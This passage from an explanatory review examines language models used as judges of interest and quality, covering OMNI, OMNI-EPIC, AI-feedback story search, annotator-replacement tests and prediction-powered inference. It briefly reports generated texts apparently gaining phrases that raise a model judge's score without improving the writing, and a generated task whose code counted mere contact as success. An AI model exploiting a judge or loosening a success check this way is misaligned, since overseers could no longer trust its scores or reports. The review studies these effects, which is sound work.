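The label reduces collecting seven pieces of wood from two thirds of the agent's practice to about one attempt in 500. The pickaxe gets twice as much practice as collecting wood with or without the label, because the language model can only veto tasks. The agent still divides its time among the remaining tasks according to learning progress.

### What the agents learned

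Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with learning progress alone and with uniform sampling, which gives every task the same chance of being chosen. They ran each method ten times in each of three simulated worlds. The table gives the median number of tasks learned. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time in Crafter and BabyAI, or at least 60% in AI2-THOR.

| World | Possible tasks | Uniform sampling | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
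|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 1,128 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | unlimited | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In the Crafter experiments, the 15 tasks from the original game that had nothing to do with survival counted as interesting. Another 90 "boring" tasks each repeated an interesting one several times, and the agent always failed the remaining 1,023. Uniform sampling wasted most of the agent's practice on the impossible tasks. Sampling by learning progress avoided them but spent much of the practice on the repeats, and its agent learned 9 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 14 for OMNI's agent.

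OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring tasks, although it hardly practised them. Subtracting the interesting tasks from the totals leaves about 68 boring tasks for OMNI and 46 for learning progress alone. This is probably because many of Crafter's harder tasks require the agent to collect the same material several times. An agent that practises making tools gets better at collecting seven pieces of wood without having that as its goal.

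BabyAI is a grid of small rooms containing keys, balls, boxes and doors. A task is a sequence of one to five instructions, such as going to an object and then opening a door. GPT-4 replaced GPT-3 as the judge and gave its reasons before its labels. Agents trained with OMNI learned twice as many tasks as those trained with learning progress alone, but their average success over all tasks was only 0.75%, compared with 0.59% for learning progress.

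AI2-THOR simulates a realistic kitchen with no limit on the number of possible tasks, so a program can't label them all. Instead, GPT-4 read what the agent could and could not yet do and proposed three new tasks at a time. It also wrote each task as a series of states that a program could check. For slicing a potato, the potato had to come into view, then the knife, and finally the potato had to be sliced.

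The kitchen result has the largest ratio in the table but is the weakest evidence about interest. OMNI prompted GPT-4 for tasks that were both learnable and interesting, while the other two methods received random sequences of up to ten states. One random task called for breaking an egg, leaving a potato in the sink and cutting up some bread. Most of the random tasks were too hard, so GPT-4's judgement of difficulty could explain much of OMNI's lead. The program also tested each agent only on tasks from its own training, so the methods had no common test.

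### Who decided which tasks were interesting?

To test how well the language model judged interest, Zhang and colleagues compared it with a fixed list of interesting tasks, which they called an oracle. Tasks on the list got a weight of 1 and all others got 0.001. In Crafter, the list held the same 15 tasks. In BabyAI, it held only single-instruction tasks, on the grounds that an agent should learn those before any combination. Agents trained with the oracle did about as well as OMNI's agents. Only one of the comparisons, made at four points during training, showed a statistically significant difference.

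They take the match as a sign that language models capture key aspects of what people find interesting. But the oracle is their own list, and the paper, including its appendices, reports no study in which anyone else rated the tasks. The comparison also measures how much the agents learned, not how often GPT-3's labels matched the list. The labels could differ from the list on many tasks and still produce equally good agents.

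The worked examples in GPT-3's prompt also gave it a strong hint. They marked repeats of a mastered task as boring, and every boring task in the main Crafter experiment was a repeat. GPT-3 only had to extend the pattern from two and three pieces of wood to larger numbers and other materials, which is much easier than recognising without help what people would find boring.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this reading. They replaced GPT-3 with a sentence-embedding model, which turns each task description into a list of numbers so that similar descriptions are close together. A clustering program grouped the descriptions, and once a group contained an interesting task, the rest of the group counted as boring. When the only boring tasks were repeats, agents trained this way did as well as OMNI's. Similar wording is enough to identify the repeats, so the main Crafter result can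 be achieved without knowledge of what humans find interesting.

When the boring tasks also included pairs, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", OMNI's agents learned 96 tasks, compared with 67 for learning progress alone and 101 for the oracle. They also significantly outperformed agents trained with the embedding model instead of the language model. The embedding model could mistake a pair of familiar tasks for something new because the pair's description is long and unusual. It could also overlook "collect coal", which may be new to the agent, because the wording is so close to "collect wood". Recognising that an agent learns little from doing two mastered tasks in a row requires some reasoning about the agent, so this result is the best evidence in the paper that GPT-3 contributed more than a measure of similarity.

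Zhang and colleagues found a different problem when they added synonymous tasks, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled the synonyms boring, as most people probably would. But the agent's input treated each new word as unrelated to the old one, so the agent had to learn "gather wood" separately. The oracle therefore counted synonyms as interesting. OMNI learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 for learning progress alone, while the oracle reached 389.

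They then added a sentence to the prompt explaining that the agent had no knowledge of language. GPT-3 changed its labels, and OMNI learned 393 tasks. The correction helped the agent, but it meant that GPT-3 now had to judge what would be new to a learner unlike any human player, rather than something close to what a human player would find interesting. An operator who wants the agent to learn as much as possible should prefer the corrected prompt, even though GPT-3's answers may be further from what people find interesting.

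The gain in learning is solid, since it appeared in all three worlds, but the experiments did not test whether the model agreed with people about what is interesting. Zhang and colleagues expected any such judge to show faults once a system optimised against it, and proposed updating it with human feedback.

### Letting the model write the world as well

OMNI could choose only among tasks that its simulated worlds already allowed. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed much of this restriction by having language models write each task as a computer program. The program builds the surroundings, controls any moving objects, gives rewards and checks whether the robot has succeeded. In principle, such programs could describe anything a computer can simulate, but the experiments used a single physics simulator and mostly a small wheeled robot, modelled on R2-D2 from *Star Wars*,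 that could drive, turn and jump.

The system keeps an archive of tasks that robots have learned or failed to learn, and each new task goes through the following steps:

1. The program picks a task from the archive at random and finds the most similar ones, up to five learned and five failed. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, reads them and describes a new task that should be learnable and interesting.
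2. A language model turns the description into code. If the code fails to run, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
3. GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. If not, the system throws it away.
4. A robot trains on the task, starting from the skills of a robot that learned a similar one. The result goes into the archive, and a failed task first gets a revision and another attempt.

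The check in step 3 is necessary because Claude is given only a small part of the archive when it proposes a task, so it may repeat a task from another part. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a researcher who gets an idea from a few papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new. They also rely on the observation that models often judge a solution more easily than they produce one.

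In one run, robots learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and a robot learned to cross that too. Another robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, and later tasks with platforms left out the pushing. With the same amount of training per task, robots that started from earlier skills learned a median of 63.2% of the tasks, compared with 36.8% for robots that started from scratch.

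Faldor and colleagues also had the system propose 200 tasks without training any robots, assuming that every task succeeded. The tasks became elaborate. In one, the robot had to clear a construction site by picking up bricks, metal and planks and sorting them into bins while avoiding a bulldozer. The robot can't pick anything up, and the code for the task counted any contact with debris as a pick-up. A run without training can show how varied the proposals are, but not whether they are worth practising.

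### What the request for interest added

OMNI's kitchen experiment could not separate interest from difficulty. Faldor and colleagues came closer by removing the request for interesting tasks from the prompts and skipping the check in step 3, while still asking for learnable tasks. To measure variety, they converted every task into numbers with an embedding model, placed the tasks on a two-dimensional grid and counted the squares that contained at least one task. The full system covered significantly more squares than the version without interest. But they ran each version only three times, and in shorter runs with real training the difference was not always significant.

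They also counted the new tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard and that a robot eventually solved. Over five runs of each, the full system scored higher than the version without judgements of interest. It also led on a stricter count, called ANNECS-OMNI, which included only tasks that a language model also considered interesting. The stricter count alone would be circular evidence, because the same kind of judgement steered the search, but the ordinary count avoids this problem.

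For the full system, the two counts were identical because the judge considered every learned task interesting. GPT-4o rarely rejected tasks during the runs either. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, robots learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and GPT-4o rejected only one as uninteresting. Claude may have proposed good tasks, but the prompt also made rejection difficult. A task counted as interesting if it was any one of novel, surprising, fun to watch, challenging or useful. In Abdullahu and Grabner's study, almost every photograph also counted as interesting when they asked about it alone, so a comparison between two proposed tasks might have revealed more.

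Prompting for interesting tasks was not enough without also considering difficulty. In another run, the model was prompted for interesting tasks but no longer for tasks suited to the robot's current skills, and robots learned none of them. This was a single run, and the prompt also called for rich surroundings with many objects, which may have made the tasks harder.

Faldor and colleagues showed fifty online participants videos of robots attempting tasks and asked whether each robot had succeeded. The participants agreed with the program's own success check 72.7% of the time. They could easily have said whether the tasks were interesting too, but the researchers did not ask. The study therefore supports the system's record of which tasks the robots learned, with a fair amount of error, but does not test its judge of interest.

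It is also unclear how well such a judge would recognise something that is new to people and not just to the robot. Faldor and colleagues searched online and found no copies of the generated worlds, but they could not rule out that the worlds resembled examples in the models' training data. They suggest that a growing archive might help the models judge tasks unlike anything people have written about, but leave the question to future work.

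### Searching for good stories of different kinds

A robot's progress gives at least some evidence of whether a task was worth setting, but a short story provides no similar evidence. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used a language model to judge both how good a text was and what kind of text it was. Four of them also co-wrote OMNI. Theirs is the only paper in this line of work that compared the model's judgements with people's.

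Quality-diversity search looks for the best example of each kind instead of a single best example overall. One of the tasks was a short story about a spy and a politician. The program divides stories into bins, for instance along a line from romance to horror, and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a story from one of the bins.
2. A language model reads the story along with other examples and writes a new one.
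3. A model judge decides how good the new story is and which bin it belongs in.
4. The new story enters its bin if the bin is empty or if the story scores higher than the one already there.

The judge answers short questions, such as whether a text is a high-quality story on the topic, and the program uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the score. A similar question places the story on a scale from romance to horror, which is divided into bins. Equal steps in probability did not correspond to equal changes in the stories, so Bradley and colleagues made the bins narrower near the two ends of the scale.

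The method was tested on stories and on opinion pieces about eating vegetables, with five runs of 2,000 texts each. The total score is the sum of the quality scores of the best text in each bin. By the model judge's scores, the method clearly beat every alternative, including one that kept the 100 highest-scoring texts regardless of variety.

People then rated the quality of a selection of the texts and assigned each to a category, without knowing which method had produced it. The table gives averages over the opinion pieces and two sets of stories. The combined score adds up people's quality ratings over the categories they recognised, and the last two columns show how often two judges agreed.

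| Method | Combined score from people | Quality rating | Model and person agree | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same examples in every prompt | 0.767 | 4.133 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| Same examples in shuffled order | 0.696 | 3.500 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Examples drawn from all earlier texts | 0.606 | 3.300 | 0.733 | 0.600 |
| Examples drawn from the best 100 texts | 0.650 | 3.533 | 0.633 | 0.733 |
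| Quality-diversity search | 0.772 | 3.900 | 0.833 | 0.800 |

The model agreed with people on the category about as often as people agreed with one another (0.74 and 0.73, averaged over the five methods). But deciding whether a story ends happily or tragically is much easier than deciding whether it is interesting, so we can infer little from this about how well the model judges interest.

The method's advantage was also smaller when people rated the texts. Its combined score was almost the same as that of the simplest alternative, which used the same hand-written examples every time, and readers rated that alternative's individual texts more highly. The method's large lead in the model judge's scores therefore partly reflected that judge's particular preferences. The readers were Bradley and co-authors, along with selected colleagues. Hiding the source of each text protected against favouritism,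 but these readers may still have shared the designers' idea of a good story.

The model judge's quality scores mostly followed people's ratings, but less closely for texts that scored between 0.995 and 1. This matters because the search keeps whichever text scores highest. Bradley and colleagues suspect that some texts had come to contain phrases that raised the judge's score without improving the writing.

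The search also covers only the kinds of variety that its designers specify. When they asked for stories ranging from a heroic spy to a heroic politician, many of the results focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. A writer of such a story would care about that interaction, but no bin represented it. Bradley and colleagues propose asking a language model which differences people would care about. This would apply OMNI's approach to the categories instead of the items.

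With a stronger model, instructions alone could provide much of the benefit of searching. In one test, GPT-4 wrote and judged 200 poems across five genres and five tones. A search that rewrote earlier poems scored 130, compared with 76 for poems written without instructions about genre or tone. But when the search specified a genre and tone, it did no better overall than asking for a poem of that kind each time. Rewriting did let a user carry images from an earlier poem into the new ones.

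*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant that uses human judgements in place of the written categories Bradley and colleagues relied on. People judge which items are more alike, and the system learns from their answers which differences to spread its search over. Researchers don't have to name the differences in advance, but they still need people to make the comparisons.

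### Testing the judge against a field's own choices

A more recent system has a language model write short programs that score how interesting a mathematical concept is, instead of asking the model to judge each concept. It comes from Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, whose 2025 tests of HR's measures were described earlier. The system uses a program's scores to guide the building of a theory, counts how many concepts from a list that mathematicians already recognise appear in the process, and has the language model improve the programs that did best.

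This provides a firmer check than the 15 tasks in Crafter, because the list consists of concepts that mathematicians use. It also makes the judgement easier to inspect, since anyone can read the program that produced a score. But the count includes only rediscovered concepts, so a measure gets no credit for leading to a concept that mathematicians would admire but have not yet thought of.

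## Measuring agreement with people and correcting for error

Only one of the experiments on open-ended search, the search for good stories, compared the model judge with people. The model and a human reader chose the same category 74% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the two would agree by chance and how much people differ among themselves. Several measures account for one or the other, but each leaves something out.

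### What the common measures leave out

Suppose twenty members of a library rate 100 talks from 0 to 100, and a model rates the same talks. The simplest comparison is the correlation between the members' average rating of each talk and the model's rating. The correlation is 1 when the two sets of ratings, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line, whatever its height and slope. A model that gives 80 to talks the members rate at 40, and 90 to talks they rate at 60, can therefore have a perfect correlation. It puts the talks in the right order, but a librarian who books every talk the model rates above 70 will book some that the members dislike. Averaging also removes the differences between members, so a high correlation doesn't mean the model predicts any one member's ratings well.

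Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because a different twenty members would give somewhat different averages. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best result possible. To find it, a program splits the members at random into two groups of ten, correlates the groups' averages, and repeats this for many splits. Suppose the typical correlation is $r = 0.6$. Twenty people give a steadier average than ten, and the Spearman-Brown formula estimates how well the averages of these twenty would correlate with those of another twenty:

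$$r_{20} = \frac{2r}{1+r} = \frac{1.2}{1.6} = 0.75.$$

A model that predicted the average of the entire membership exactly would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$ with the averages of these twenty, so a model that reaches 0.80 is close to the ceiling. Comparing its 0.80 with the uncorrected 0.6 would wrongly suggest that it does better than people. The ceiling accounts only for random differences between raters. If all twenty members rated a talk lower because of a misprinted title, both groups would share the error, and the ceiling would, if anything, rise.

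With labels such as "interesting" and "not interesting", chance agreement becomes a problem. Two members who each call 90 of the 100 talks interesting, choosing them at random, will still agree on about 82. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by dividing the raters' actual disagreement, $D_o$, by the amount that chance alone would produce, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

If the two members agree on 92 talks, alpha is about $1 - 0.08/0.18 = 0.56$. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a negative value means the raters disagree more than they would by chance. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some skip items. It can also count large differences more heavily than small ones when the ratings are scores.

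In Abdullahu and Grabner's photograph study, a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 99.9% on the photographs that people agreed about, but its alpha would have been about zero. A low alpha between people is harder to interpret, because carelessness and differences in taste both lower it.

Gangloff scored rankings of theorems by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random interesting item scores above a random dull one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if they are all too high. It also doesn't account for how rare interesting items are. If 10 of 1,000 proposed talks are interesting and the AUROC is 0.95, an interesting talk has on average about 50 dull ones above it. A librarian who reads only the top ten may find few interesting talks or none.

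Researchers can compare the distribution of people's ratings with the distribution of the model's using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the ratings in one set would have to move along the scale to match the other. Suppose half the members give a talk 0 and half give it 100, while the model always gives it 50. Both averages are 50, so the error of the mean is zero. But every rating would have to move 50 points, so the Wasserstein distance is 50.

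The table compares that model with three others on the same talk.

| Model's answers | Error of the mean | Wasserstein distance | Average error per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 or 100 at random | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Always 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Each member's own rating | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three columns of figures measure average, distributional and individual agreement. On squared error, the model that picks 0 or 100 at random looks worse (5,000) than the one that always answers 50 (2,500). Training a model to reduce squared error will therefore push it towards the middle answer.

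A researcher should calculate the Wasserstein distance for each talk separately. If half the talks get 100 from everyone and half get 0, a model that swaps the two ratings is wrong about every talk, yet its ratings pooled over all talks match people's exactly. With few raters per talk, two groups of raters will also differ by chance, so the distance between them is a useful baseline.

### Can a model take one rater's place?

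None of these measures comes with a rule for how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose using the raters themselves as the standard. Their test has five steps:

1. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 items, and the model rates them too.
2. A program sets one person aside. For each item, it measures how closely the model's answer matches the remaining people's answers, and how closely the absent person's answer does. For scores, it uses the root-mean-square difference, and for labels, the share of exact matches.
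3. It calculates the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the absent person, $\rho^f$, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model, $\rho^h$. Ties count towards both.
4. A statistical test checks whether $\rho^f$ is greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost.
5. The program repeats this for every person and corrects for having run several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

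Suppose the absent member scores a talk 40, the model scores it 60, and the other two members score it 70 and 90. The absent member's root-mean-square difference from the other two is about 41 and the model's is about 22, so the model does better on that talk.

The allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. With an allowance of 0.2, a model can pass if it does at least as well as the expert on 70% of the items while the expert does at least as well as the model on 80%. A model that passes is therefore good enough for its price but may still be worse than a person.

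Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Raw accuracy was a poor guide to which tasks a model would pass. GPT-4o passed on naming the relationship between two associated words, although it matched the majority label only 38% of the time. Two people agreed on that task only 33% of the time. When choosing the better of two conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time but did not win against any of the experts. Two people agreed on that task 66% of the time.

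The test needs a fixed group of people who rate many of the same items. Crowd workers often rate a few items and leave, and many datasets don't record who gave which answer. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, developed a version for such data, usually written AltRA-Test. A program draws a random set of items, with repeats allowed, and three human answers for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, replaces one of the three answers to each item with the model's, and calculates alpha again. It does this 300 times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, alpha falls by less than

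$$\varepsilon = 0.1\,(1 - R_h),$$

where $R_h$ is the alpha of the human answers. If people agree at 0.9, the model may lower alpha by 0.01, and if they agree at 0.3, by 0.07.

Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets, including recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. The task mattered more than the prompt. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about persuasion. Agreement among people on that dataset was 0.31, and it fell to 0.18 or lower when a model's answer replaced one of theirs.

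One dataset, of small photographs, came with correct labels, so the researchers could check whether the test passed the right models. People named the object correctly 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works where a correct answer exists, but judgements of interest have no correct labels to check it against.

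### Hiding a model among the raters

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) set a different standard, under which nobody should be able to tell from the level of agreement that one of the raters is a model. They replace each person in turn with the model, recalculate alpha and compare the average with the alpha of the all-human group. The model fails if it makes the group noticeably less or more consistent. Their equivalence test assumes that the difference is too large, and the model passes only if the data rule this out in both directions. The permitted difference is a fraction of the gap in alpha between two separate groups of people.

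They tried this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. On 100 films rated from 1 to 5, alpha was 0.199 both with people alone and with the model replacing one of them, and the model passed. On 100 statements about COVID-19 that people had rated for truthfulness, alpha was 0.098 with people alone and 0.100 with the model. The model failed even though this difference was tiny, because the results varied too much to rule out a larger one.

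Both results are weaker than they look. Replacing one person's ratings of the statements with random labels lowered alpha only from 0.098 to 0.090, because changing one member of a 43-member group has little effect on alpha, whatever the replacement. For the films, the evidence in the model's favour appeared to grow as the program drew more random samples of the same 100 films. These samples contained no new judgements, though He and colleagues describe the growth as greater stability. The viewers also disagreed widely, with a human alpha of 0.199, so a model can agree with them as well as they agree with each other without being able to predict what any of them will like.

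### What a pass allows

Passing the test supports using the model as one more rater from the same pool, for similar items and with the same prompt. This is useful when each item needs a single label and the aim is to capture the judgement the raters share.

Passing the test doesn't show that the model reproduces the spread of judgements. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the raters' average score, or the majority label. Suppose that on every talk, five of ten members give a score of 0 and the other five give 100. Each member's root-mean-square distance from the other nine is about 75 points, while a model that always gives 50 is 50 points from them. The model beats every member on every talk, although its Wasserstein distance from the members' scores is 50.

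The same thing can happen with AltRA-Test. In 49 of the 71 passes, replacing a person with the model made the answers agree more than people did among themselves. This is a fault for anyone studying disagreement, and Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version in which a model also fails if it raises agreement too much. They also suggest testing each group of raters separately. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only one passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

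Passing also does not justify replacing all the raters. In AltRA-Test, two of the three answers to each item are still human. Averaging people's answers partly cancels out their individual quirks, but a model's mistake about a talk will probably recur in every copy of its answer. Neither test can detect mistakes that the model and the raters share.

Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could help a model pass by comparing it with careless raters, so anyone who reports a pass should also report how well the raters agreed. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. In their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, agreement was 0.12 for images, 0.04 for videos and 0.01 for speech clips. A pass may therefore often mean little when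 people are judging matters of taste.

### When people answer without having a view

How much an agreement figure means depends on the quality of the reference answers, which sometimes come from models instead of people. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, reports that the best cheap models agreed with the reference labels on 97% to 99% of short posts about academic research. But the labels came from three stronger models, and he used only posts on which all three agreed. He checked the labels himself, but no independent group of people rated the posts. The figure therefore shows that cheap models can match expensive ones on clear cases.

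Human answers can also be a poor standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue this about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of post-training that uses a reward model, in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. RLHF assumes that people have preferences about what they rate and that their ratings express those preferences.

Survey researchers have doubted both assumptions since the 1960s. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart gave only weakly related answers to some of them. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Offering "I don't know" as an option can change a survey's results considerably.

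People may also form a preference on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they respond differently to a treatment when its 90% survival rate is described as a 10% death rate. Raters may also interpret a question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean comforting. Asking them again won't reveal this difference, because each will answer consistently. "Interesting" is at least as ambiguous, since it can mean surprising, useful or merely pleasant to look at.

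Ghafouri and colleagues examined two existing datasets to see how common unstable ratings are. In one of them, PRISM, people scored chatbot replies out of 100, and some scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. Of 683 pairs of these repeat scores, 136 differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

They then classified 25 of the 44 inconsistent pairs with identical exchanges (57%) as non-attitudes. This classification rests partly on their own view that some content, such as a greeting, gives people nothing to have a preference about. Their finding that inconsistent ratings of trivial content were always non-attitudes therefore follows largely from the definition.

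In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. When the same person rated both requests in a pair, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person rated a request for a way around a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

These inconsistencies did not average out. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the gap in scores may arise because raters who score almost everything near 100 have little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

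The researchers report that ratings were inconsistent even among people who passed attention checks, so inattention alone doesn't seem to explain the problem. They also argue that a better statistical model of noise wouldn't be enough, because the right treatment depends on why a rating is unstable. They would discard a rating if the person has no preference, but a rating that depends on wording still contains information about how people react to that wording.

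About 80% of the PRISM pairs differed by less than 15 points, as did roughly 70% of the equivalent PluriHarms pairs, so the evidence doesn't show that human ratings are generally meaningless. But it does show that studies should report how well people agree with their own earlier answers alongside the noise ceiling. If a person's two ratings of the same items correlate at 0.5, even a model that perfectly predicted that person's settled views would correlate at only about $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ with either set. A study can estimate this limit with little extra effort by asking some of its raters twice and letting them say that they have no opinion.

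### Correcting a model with a few human ratings

A library that accepts its members' ratings as the standard can combine them with the model's. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of items rated by both people and the model to correct the model's average on a much larger set:

$$\text{corrected mean} = \text{model's mean on many items} + \text{mean of (human} - \text{model) on a few}.$$

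Suppose the model rates 10,000 talks and its ratings average 62. On another 200 talks, chosen at random from the same collection, people's ratings average 55 and the model's average 60. The model's average is 5 points too high on those 200 talks, so the corrected mean is $62 + (55 - 60) = 57$. Adding 2 to the human average of 55 gives the same result, since the model rated the large set 2 points higher on average than the small one.

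The correction removes the model's average error, but the precision of the result depends on how well the model's ratings track people's. Suppose both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 20. With the 200 human ratings alone, the standard error, which is the typical error due to the choice of talks, is $20/\sqrt{200} \approx 1.41$. If the correlation between human and model ratings is 0.7, the variance of the gap between them is

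$$20^2 + 20^2 - 2 \times 0.7 \times 20 \times 20 = 240.$$

The corrected mean combines the uncertainty of the average gap on 200 talks with that of the model's mean on 10,000:

$$\sqrt{\frac{240}{200} + \frac{400}{10{,}000}} = \sqrt{1.24} \approx 1.11.$$

So the standard error falls only from 1.41 to 1.11. Reaching that precision with human ratings alone would take about 323 of them, so the 10,000 model ratings add as much precision as about 123 more human ones.

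The library can lower the standard error to 1.02 by giving the model's ratings less weight, multiplying them by about 0.69 in both parts of the formula. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula that produces the same result, assuming the researcher uses the model's ratings to predict people's ratings instead of taking them at face value. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies similar weights to rankings built from comparisons. If the weight is zero, the human ratings alone determine the result.

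The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. The last column shows how many extra human ratings would improve precision as much as the 10,000 weighted model ratings do.

| Correlation | Standard error, unweighted | Standard error, weighted | Worth in human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.69 | 1.35 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.23 | 65 |
| 0.7 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 185 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 771 |

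When the correlation is 0.5 or lower, the unweighted correction is less precise than the 200 human ratings alone. With the right weight, even a poor model helps a little, so a model doesn't need to pass a replaceability test to be useful.

Adding more model ratings soon stops reducing the number of human ratings a study needs. Kim shows that a study that would need $n^*$ human ratings without a model still needs at least $n^*(1 - \rho^2)$ with one, however many items the model rates, where $\rho$ is the correlation between model and human ratings. At a correlation of 0.7, that is 51% of the original number. In one of her examples, where the correlation is about 0.84, a study can get the precision of 200 human ratings from only 65 if the model rates 2,000 items.

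She also recommends collecting more human ratings where the model predicts people poorly. In her example, with 500 items whose ratings the model predicts well and 500 whose ratings it predicts badly, the most efficient design uses 33 human ratings for the first group and 61 for the second. However, in the cases she tried, such designs saved at most 12.9% of the human ratings compared with sampling both groups at the same rate.

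Gains in practice can be small too. In one set of tasks in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), the range of uncertainty with earlier forms of the method was still 93% as wide as with human ratings alone. The paper's own method reduced it to 85%, equivalent to having about 38% more human ratings. Haman cites a theoretical limit from Dorner and colleagues (2024). When a model judges another model and is no better than it, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

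Prediction-powered inference corrects an average, not the individual ratings. Subtracting 5 from every talk's score leaves the talks in the same order, so any mistakes in the ranking remain. The method also assumes that the human ratings are correct, so if the members answered without having a view, the library gets a more precise estimate of those answers. The 5-point gap applies only to talks like the 200 in the sample. If the library books the 20 talks that the model rates highest, it will probably pick some that the model has overrated by much more than 5 points, and it needs new human ratings of those 20 to check.

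## How well models match people on what is interesting

OMNI's developers used a language model to decide what people would find interesting, without asking any people. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people to rate mathematics problems. They recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, with a notice telling people to take part only if they found such problems interesting. Each participant thought about ten problems for at least a minute each, then rated how interesting and how difficult each one was from 0 to 100. The instructions let participants interpret "interesting" as they wished.

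Eight of the ten problems came from American school competitions. For each of these, a participant saw either the original or a variant written by the researchers, for instance with smaller numbers or a step removed. One original asks for the tenth number Lucius says when counting backward from 100 by 7s, and its variant asks for the fifth. The other two problems were the same for everyone, a hard system of equations and "What is 28 + 13?". The researchers excluded participants who rated the sum above 90 for interest. The remaining ratings cover 18 problems, most of them rated by roughly 30 people.

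Twelve models from five developers then rated the same problems, 20 times each at temperature 1. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, to OpenAI's GPT-5.

### Agreement on the average

Mishra and colleagues compared each model's average rating of each problem with people's average rating. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in people's averages that a straight-line prediction from the model's averages would account for, ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. Mistral's models did best. When the researchers split the people at random into two groups, the squared correlation between the groups' averages was 0.72.

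The best models came fairly close to the noise ceiling, and the worst fell well short of it. The ceiling is about 0.92, the score for a model that predicted the population's average exactly, using the Spearman-Brown correction for all 30 or so people. The best models seem to agree with people more closely than people agree with one another, but the figure for agreement between people, 0.72, comes from groups of only about 15.

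Eighteen problems are too few to say much about which model is best. Even if the problems were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.50 to 0.91 for a score of 0.78, and from about 0.11 to 0.77 for a score of 0.48. The problems are not independent, because each variant closely resembles its original. The problem "What is 28 + 13?" probably also raises the scores, because most people and most models will put it near the bottom, and the researchers had removed the people who disagreed most.

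### Interest and difficulty

Many people enjoy an easy problem with a neat trick and find some hard problems tedious. The squared correlation between each participant's ratings of interest and difficulty averaged 0.47 and varied widely from person to person. It was between 0.90 and 0.96 for the four models that the researchers class as reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and 0.86 for GPT-5. A teacher who asked one of these models for the most interesting problem would usually get the one it rated hardest.

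Part of this gap may come from how the figures were calculated. Each person rated a problem once, and random error in single ratings lowers any correlation, while the models' figures appear to use averages of 20 answers. Squaring a correlation also hides whether it is positive or negative, so a participant who found every hard problem dull would count the same as one who found them all fascinating. But Mistral 7B scored only 0.41, so repeated answers don't always produce a figure near 1.

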